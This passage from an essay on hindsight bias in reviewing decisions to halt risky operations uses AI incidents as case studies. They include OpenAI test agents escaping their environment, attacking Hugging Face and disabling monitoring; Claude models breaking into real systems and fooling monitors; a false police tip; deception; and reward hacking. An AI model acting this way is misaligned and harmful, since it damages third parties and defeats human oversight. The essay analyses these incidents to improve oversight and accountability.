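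| What the complaint cites | Was it clear before the attack? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. | Yes, but only as a general danger. |
| OpenAI knew its models could act destructively, and it removed some safeguards for testing. | Yes, if California is right about what OpenAI knew. |
| In the weeks before the attack, there were signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. | The signs existed, by California's account, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed them. |
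| OpenAI's agents carried out similar attacks elsewhere. | OpenAI and others identified these after the Hugging Face attack. |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. | OpenAI gave the state this total after the attack. The total does not show when OpenAI learned of each case. |
| Agents could disable monitoring, and more capable models were harder to supervise. | OpenAI reported these findings in October and November. |

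The signs in the third row matter most. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them, but ignoring signs and missing them are very different failings. If managers saw that agents had escaped and let the tests continue, they made a shutdown decision, probably a bad one. If nobody noticed, there was no shutdown decision to judge, and the fault lay in the monitoring.

Other accounts have dropped the distinction. Bonta later wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) describes the allegation as being that OpenAI ignored "obvious signs". In a separate lawsuit, a nonprofit claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360's headline is *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging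 Face, Suit Says*). A review would have to use records made before the attack to establish whether the signs were obvious.

The general warnings in the first two rows are better reasons for OpenAI to have isolated and watched its tests properly than to have stopped them on a particular day. But justifying a halt would have taken much less evidence than at Fukushima, because pausing a test costs much less. If a pause costs $1 million and a break-in would do $50 million of harm (both figures are invented), the Hand formula requires a pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2%.

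A reviewer would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each case was and when staff learned of it before treating the figure of 80 as damning. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of the attacks on other organisations as earlier cases. If an attack happened in June but nobody discovered it until August, it could not have prompted anyone to stop in July, though it may show that OpenAI should have been watching more closely.

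The findings from October and November are relevant to the lawsuit because California also wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates, and whether to grant one depends on the current danger. The findings don't show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July, but a judge who reads them to decide on the order may also find the July attack more foreseeable.

The state's record is thin. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the company is withholding internal records, a court may reasonably treat the attack itself as some evidence that staff had seen signs of trouble, as in Sanchirico's example of the two urns. Incident-reporting laws could help later reviewers, since a report filed soon after an incident shows what the company knew by then.

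OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit lists what it has done since the attack, such as strengthening safeguards and notifying affected organisations, but does not address whether the company should have stopped the tests. OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This helps its case only if the others also found the problem late, because if they had known about it before July, OpenAI would have had more reason to expect it.

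### Anthropic's reviews of its own tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found its own incidents late. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, starting in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

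The search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Most disaster inquiries lack a record like this, which includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Perhaps nobody felt any need to stop because the average risk of a single run was tiny, but a company that does well over 100,000 runs can expect several break-ins at that rate.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The company had therefore kept running tests of this kind for about six months after the first known break-in. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the faulty setup until July, so this was not a decision to continue despite a warning. The July report lists checks that could have exposed the problem sooner, including verifying that the tests were offline and monitoring them live. It does not discuss whether Anthropic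 should have suspended the tests before 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later acknowledged that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run.

In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also said it had published findings of milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Those findings look like warnings in hindsight, and a reviewer judging how strong they were would need to know how many models showed the same mild faults and never did anything serious.

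Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors detected the behaviour reliably, but another set missed the worst case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. This result can help prevent a repeat, but it does not show that Anthropic should have had those monitors in April, because the right test is easier to design once the failure is known, as with the cut-off switch at Buncefield.

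The September assessment corrected two of the July report's judgments. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models' behaviour, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. That criticism concerns how the company used evidence it already had, so it does not depend on hindsight.

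The other correction concerned a model that stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, and it kept attacking on most of these attempts, so the good outcome may have been luck. Reviewers can't replay human decisions like this, so they rarely get such direct evidence that an outcome has misled them.

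Anthropic carried out all these reviews itself and had an obvious interest in their conclusions. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those terms would let METR look for earlier warnings, which the OpenAI investigation could not do.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

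On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

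The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The gap between the tip and the notice was 81 days. A reviewer would need to know when Anthropic discovered the tip to judge the delay fairly, because only the time after that was a delay in reporting. The police did not complain about a failure to halt the tests. Cutting off every test from the internet on 23 July would have been five days too late to prevent the tip.

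Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described this and other unintended actions on real websites. The company called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It was right to do so even though the harm was small, because a model that works around a restriction may reveal the same fault whether it does little damage or a great deal.

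### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

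No court, regulator or outside evaluator appears to have reviewed this decision. News reports attributed it to the test results, and there was no accident to compare it with. What OpenAI lost by holding the model back is also hard to judge from outside, although it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's motives are unclear because it was already under investigation over Hugging Face, but poor test results would have been a good reason to hold the model back even without an investigation.

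A reviewer could learn more about this halt than about most plant closures, because OpenAI could run further tests on the shelved model. Those tests would be imperfect evidence, since models may behave differently in real use. The decision also covered only a release, and holding back a release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was already testing them internally.

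Anthropic has tried to measure what some of its precautions prevented. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating on its tasks, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Researchers later trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its test environment. Neither the original model nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved as badly.

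This is better evidence for a precaution than the absence of a disaster, but it probably overstates the benefit because the researchers deliberately included a much larger share of flawed tasks than the training would otherwise have had. Anthropic also published the results a month after disclosing its own incidents, when it had good reason to draw attention to the precautions it had taken.

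## Which changes would make reviews fairer?

The most promising changes are to have officials write down their estimates and reasons when they make a decision, and to review a sample of all decisions instead of only those that ended in disaster. Reminding reviewers about hindsight helps much less. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, no technique eliminates hindsight bias, and most of the experiments on remedies used lawsuits or medical cases, not shutdown decisions.

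A fairer review can still lead to worse decisions, because most remedies reduce the blame for disasters and do nothing about the blame for halts. In the threshold model, if an official's chance of blame after a disaster falls from 67% to 33%, she halts at a risk of 9.1% instead of 4.5%. If the social threshold is 1%, she was already halting too late, and the fairer review delays her further. Peters makes a related argument that biased verdicts in lawsuits may partly make up for injured people who never claim. In one Californian study, only one in ten patients injured by negligence made a claim, so hospitals paid for a fraction of the harm they did. His argument is weaker for a famous disaster, because more of the victims are likely to claim.

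### Warnings and exercises

Simple warnings mostly fail, as the judge's reminders seemed to in the drawbridge experiment. Gordon reports that paying people for accuracy, urging them to try harder and telling them they would be held accountable for their performance have not worked either. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the bias.

Some stronger messages have reduced the bias. In 2002, Clarkson, Emby and Watt tested instructions on mock jurors judging an auditor. Describing hindsight bias made no difference, but the bias shrank when the researchers added that the auditor could not have had the later information and that using it would be unfair. Another version, which stressed how a negligence finding would affect the auditor's career and finances, practically eliminated the effect of the outcome. Peters describes a mock trial in which the defence lawyer's closing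 speech against second-guessing reduced hindsight bias by more than 70%. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, likewise found that jurors were more likely to follow instructions that came with an explanation.

But a message that arouses sympathy for the defendant may only add a second bias in the opposite direction. Gordon points out that a badly injured plaintiff can also appeal to sympathy, and more effectively.

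In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) suspected that earlier instructions had failed because people received them after learning the facts. He gave 132 people recruited online one of two short cases. In one, a student's prank with a fake gun caused his roommate's grandfather to have a heart attack. In the other, people who had attended a heated political rally killed two congressmen. Half the participants first read that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, along with an instruction to try to view the facts as if they did not know the outcome. They put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among those who did not get the instruction (p = 0.007).

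This doesn't show that the instruction reduced bias, because nobody judged the cases without knowing the outcome. If people who didn't know it would have said 55%, the instruction made the answers less accurate. Telling people that others guess too high may lower every answer. A researcher could check this by giving a similar instruction to a foresight group. Timing is also a doubtful explanation, because the wording Peters quotes from the drawbridge experiment shows that the judge gave his first reminder before the evidence, apparently without effect.

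Asking reviewers to write down why things could have turned out differently has a better record. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those who were told were less likely to show hindsight bias if they had to give a reason for each diagnosis. Gordon considers this the most consistently successful technique of its kind, although it reduces the bias without removing it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that asking people for a few alternative outcomes reduced the bias but asking for many increased it, probably because people took the difficulty of thinking of more as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. Reviewers should therefore list two or three alternatives.

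An exercise may succeed where a warning fails because it gives reviewers an alternative to their first explanation. From a warning, they learn that their estimate is too high but not what a better one would be. They still have the explanation they formed when they learned the outcome, in which every fact seems to lead to disaster. To write down a reason for a different outcome, they have to look for facts that don't fit that explanation, such as an inspection that found the pipe sound. Other findings support this account. Hindsight bias practically disappears when people learn that an unforeseeable event, such as a freak storm, caused the outcome. Roese and Vohs also report that considering other possible causes of the same outcome can reduce the bias.

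Anderson and colleagues (1997) asked judges reviewing an auditor's decision to name everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. According to Gordon, this eliminated outcome bias, though it is a single study that did not measure probability estimates. Listing alternative outcomes did not help practising judges in the one study that tried it.

The same exercise would suit shutdown decisions. After a disaster, reviewers would list the people a needless halt would have hurt, such as patients who depend on electricity. After a false alarm, they would list the people who could have died if the danger had been real and the official had ignored it. Using the exercise only after disasters would make officials less ready to halt, while using it in both cases would give them more reason to act on the actual risk.

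### Hiding the outcome

In a split (bifurcated) trial, jurors decide who was at fault before they hear how much harm followed. This might help because mock jurors let the severity of an injury influence their view of the defendant's liability, although in law it should affect only the amount of compensation (Greene, 2009, *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*).

Peters cites a 1963 study in which defendants won 56% of split trials and 34% of ordinary ones. Courts don't choose at random which trials to split, so the two groups of cases may have differed. Defendants also did better in split trials in a 1990 simulation, where plaintiffs won 62.5% of split trials and 87.5% of ordinary ones.

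Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, compared split trials with a foresight group using a version of the drawbridge case, and described the results in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants. In the foresight group, 41% voted to require a bridge operator. Among mock jurors who knew there had been a flood but not how much damage it did, 54% held the city liable, compared with 95% of those who also knew the damage. Groebe concluded that splitting the trial had eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because his article gives no group sizes, and a real difference of 13 points could easily fail to reach significance in a small experiment.

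The three groups' estimates of the probability of a flood did not differ significantly either. The damage seems to have changed the verdicts directly, so this looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias. In a second experiment, Groebe told none of the jurors how bad the damage was. 52% held the city liable when he asked them to imagine the most likely damage, and 76% did when he asked them to imagine the worst. These results conflict with the railroad study, where a loss a hundred times larger made no difference.

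A trial consultant who commented on the article objected that split trials favour defendants rather than treating both sides equally. However, they do not always save defendants money. In the 1990 simulation, juries that found for the plaintiff awarded more after a split trial. Plaintiffs won 1.4 times as often in ordinary trials, so if split trials raised the average award by 40%, a company would expect to pay the same amount in either kind of trial. *Compensating Plaintiffs and Punishing Defendants* similarly reports that, surprisingly, deciding punitive damages separately from compensation increased the punitive awards. Split trials would therefore make an official who fears being found at fault less ready to halt operations, but they might hardly affect a company that cares only about the expected bill.

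A court can hide the outcome from an expert witness more easily than from a jury. This could matter a lot, because in the abdominal pain case described earlier, knowing of a bad outcome roughly halved the share of Dutch doctors who thought the care adequate. An expert can still guess that something went wrong from being asked for an opinion. Gordon's solution is to have the expert read several files, only one of them from the disputed case, and say which decisions were negligent. If the expert condemned four files out of five, that would show that the expert's standard was very strict, not that the disputed decision was particularly bad.

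An inquiry into a shutdown decision could go further and give a panel only the file as it stood when the decision was made. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler have suggested concealing the decision as well as the outcome, so that reviewers see the options but not which one the defendant chose. Gordon doubts that many cases offer such clear options. Shutdown decisions offer clearer options than most, because the main question is usually whether to halt or continue. If the panel would have chosen differently from the manager, that counts against the manager. The panel could judge both choices by the same standard, so officials would have more reason to follow the evidence and no added reason to prefer either option.

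The main difficulty is who prepares the file. Somebody who knows about the burst pipe will tend to include every memo about pipes and leave out the hundred about other equipment. An automatic copy of the records, made at the time of the decision, would be safer than a later selection, but much longer, and it would omit anything that managers discussed only aloud. While the panel doesn't know the outcome, it also can't use it where it is fair evidence, for example that an inspection report was false. The panel could record a verdict first, then learn the outcome and explain which specific fact, if any, changed its mind. None of this would work for Fukushima, because every possible panel member would have heard of the disaster.

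### Changing the standard

Reviewers can also demand stronger proof before they blame anyone, without adjusting their estimates. Israel's Winograd Commission, which examined the government's conduct of the 2006 Lebanon war, said it had tried to counter hindsight by withholding criticism where fault was not clear. A court could do the same by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, which lawyers often take to mean a probability of about 70% instead of just over 50%. But the size of the bias varies from case to case, so a fixed correction will be too large for some defendants and too small for others. Peters thinks the change would favour defendants unfairly. If juries applied the higher standard, it would also make officials less ready to order a shutdown, but one study cited by Gordon gives reason to doubt that juries would apply it.

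Another option is to ask whether the defendant followed the accepted practice of the time. Peters describes a mock malpractice trial in which jurors sided strongly with a patient whose doctor had not ordered a mammogram. That preference disappeared in a later version, in which the defence said that medical standards did not require a mammogram. The weakness of this test is that a whole industry can be careless. Learned Hand made this point in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. An official judged by common practice will order a shutdown when others in her position would, whether or not they are right.

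The business judgment rule gives company directors more protection. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise. It can still condemn a careless process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with no written analysis, although the buyer had offered well above the market price.

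Hindsight can still affect a judge's view of what information was adequate, since a missing report looks more important once everyone knows what it would have said. The more serious objection is that the rule can protect negligent directors, who can commission a reassuring report, hold a long meeting and then do what they had always intended. But the protection has limits. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

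The rule protects a well-informed halt as much as a well-informed refusal, but it would probably make directors less ready to halt. They also have to answer for profits, which a halt usually reduces, and they would have less to fear from a court. They would, however, have a good reason to order safety studies, unlike the official in the earlier example who refused a free one.

Air accident investigators do not assign blame or liability. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of their investigations. American law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. These rules give witnesses less reason to hide mistakes, and investigators don't have to decide whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the accident. This fits the survey of German managers,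 who reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that treated failures as something to learn from.

A ban on blame does not stop investigators from overrating how obvious the danger was, so they may still recommend the wrong precautions. It can also protect people who were reckless. Annex 13 deals with this by leaving blame to separate legal proceedings, but witnesses who expect a prosecution may still stay silent, and the court will also judge with hindsight. If no-blame investigations replaced those proceedings, an official who cared only about blame would have no reason to halt. If they run alongside the courts, they should affect halts mainly by improving knowledge of the danger, which can justify more halts or fewer.

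### Writing things down first

An official can protect herself, and help a later reviewer, by recording her estimate of the probability of disaster, the losses she expects from a halt and the reasons for her decision. The reviewer can then use her probability in the Hand formula instead of estimating one after the event. Gordon cites two studies in which people remembered their own forecasts with less bias when they could see the notes they had made at the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes also help a reviewer judge what somebody else could have foreseen, which is the task in an inquiry.

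However, officials may shape their records with a later inquiry in mind. An official who wants to keep a plant open can record a 0.5% risk of an accident when she believes it is 3%. Reviewers can't detect this from a single accident, but they can by comparing many estimates with what happened. Suppose managers across an industry recorded a 1% risk before each of 200 separate decisions to continue, and six accidents followed instead of the expected two. If 1% had been right each time, six or more accidents would happen less than 2% of the time. Officials may also avoid recording anything, as Madarász's model predicts, unless reviewers treat a missing record as a fault. With honest records, reviewers could tie blame more closely to the risk officials knew about, without pushing them towards halting or continuing.

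Halt criteria agreed in advance remove some of the official's discretion. Many airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height, often 1,000 feet. A reviewer can check whether the aircraft met the criteria without estimating how likely a crash was. The American judges who ruled on police searches may have resisted hindsight for a similar reason. Gordon notes that they rule on searches before and after the outcome, so they can develop rules of thumb that suit both.

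A criterion helps only with dangers that somebody anticipated. PG&E's wind limits did not apply to the transmission line that started the Camp Fire. Reviewers can also judge the criterion with hindsight instead of the decision, as Edison's critics did when a gust just below the company's usual range for shutoffs preceded the Eaton Fire. And people may ignore a rule if nothing bad happens when they break it. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry group, has reported that crews abandon only about 3% of the landings that their airline's rules require them to abandon.

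Shutdown criteria make officials more willing to order a halt when the threshold is met, because the decision is easy to defend, and less willing when it isn't, because they would have to explain why they departed from the rule. Whether this improves decisions depends on where the threshold is. The people who set it should weigh the losses a halt would cause against the harm it is expected to prevent, and do so before a particular case gives them a reason to prefer one answer.

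### Reviewing ordinary decisions too

Even an unbiased reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion if she studies only disasters. Suppose managers continue after 900 warnings and nine disasters follow. An inquiry finds that a safety inspection was overdue in six of the nine. Without knowing how often inspections were overdue in the other 891 cases, the reviewer can't tell whether overdue inspections made a disaster more likely.

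Reviewers could find out by examining 90 of the 891 uneventful decisions, chosen at random. The table shows how two different results would change the interpretation of the same nine disasters.

| Overdue inspections in the sample | Estimated risk of disaster when overdue | Estimated risk when up to date |
|---|---|---|
| 54 of 90 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 90 | 11% | 0.4% |

In the first row, overdue inspections were normal and barely distinguished the disasters from the rest. In the second, they were a strong warning that managers should have acted on. Nine disasters are too few for precise estimates, but without the sample the reviewer could not tell the two situations apart. Anthropic's search of its test runs made this kind of comparison possible.

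The sample should also include halts. Reviewers often can't discover whether a halt was necessary, but they can check whether the evidence justified it. An official who halts for good reasons would have a favourable review on record, even if people later call the halt a false alarm. The reviews would also identify officials who halt at every rumour.

Reviewing a sample of uneventful decisions to continue could also bring an official's threshold for halting closer to the social threshold of 1%. The official who halts at a 4.5% risk does so because she expects 0.3 units of blame for a halt and 6.7 for a disaster. If reviewers also examine 20% of uneventful decisions to continue, and she receives one unit of blame when they correctly find that the risk was above 1%, she can expect about 0.2 units for running the plant above that risk even if nothing happens. She therefore halts at about 1.5%.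 If they examine 30%, she halts at 1%. The reviews make her more willing to halt only when the risk is high enough to make a halt worthwhile, because reviewers don't penalise her for continuing at a lower risk.

This depends on reviewers judging uneventful decisions correctly, and a good outcome can make a reckless decision look sound. According to Gordon, events that almost ended badly make people think about what could have happened, while dangerous conditions that caused no visible trouble tend to reassure them. Reviewers should therefore read the sampled files without knowing the outcome. That is much easier with routine decisions than with a notorious disaster, though the sample could include a disaster file if its details were not too familiar.

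Beyth-Marom and Zakay proposed in 1987 that commissions of inquiry should routinely investigate a wider class of cases, including ones that ended well. Gordon considers this impractical for high-profile inquiries and useless for events that have no comparable cases. A full inquiry into every sampled decision would cost too much, but reviewers could read a short file on most of them and investigate only a few in depth. Airlines already do something similar by analysing data from ordinary flights, including landings that pilots should have abandoned but completed safely. Power companies and plant operators could also supply enough cases. An official deciding whether to evacuate the area around a volcano has too few comparable decisions to sample, so reviewers would have to rely mainly on what she wrote down at the time.
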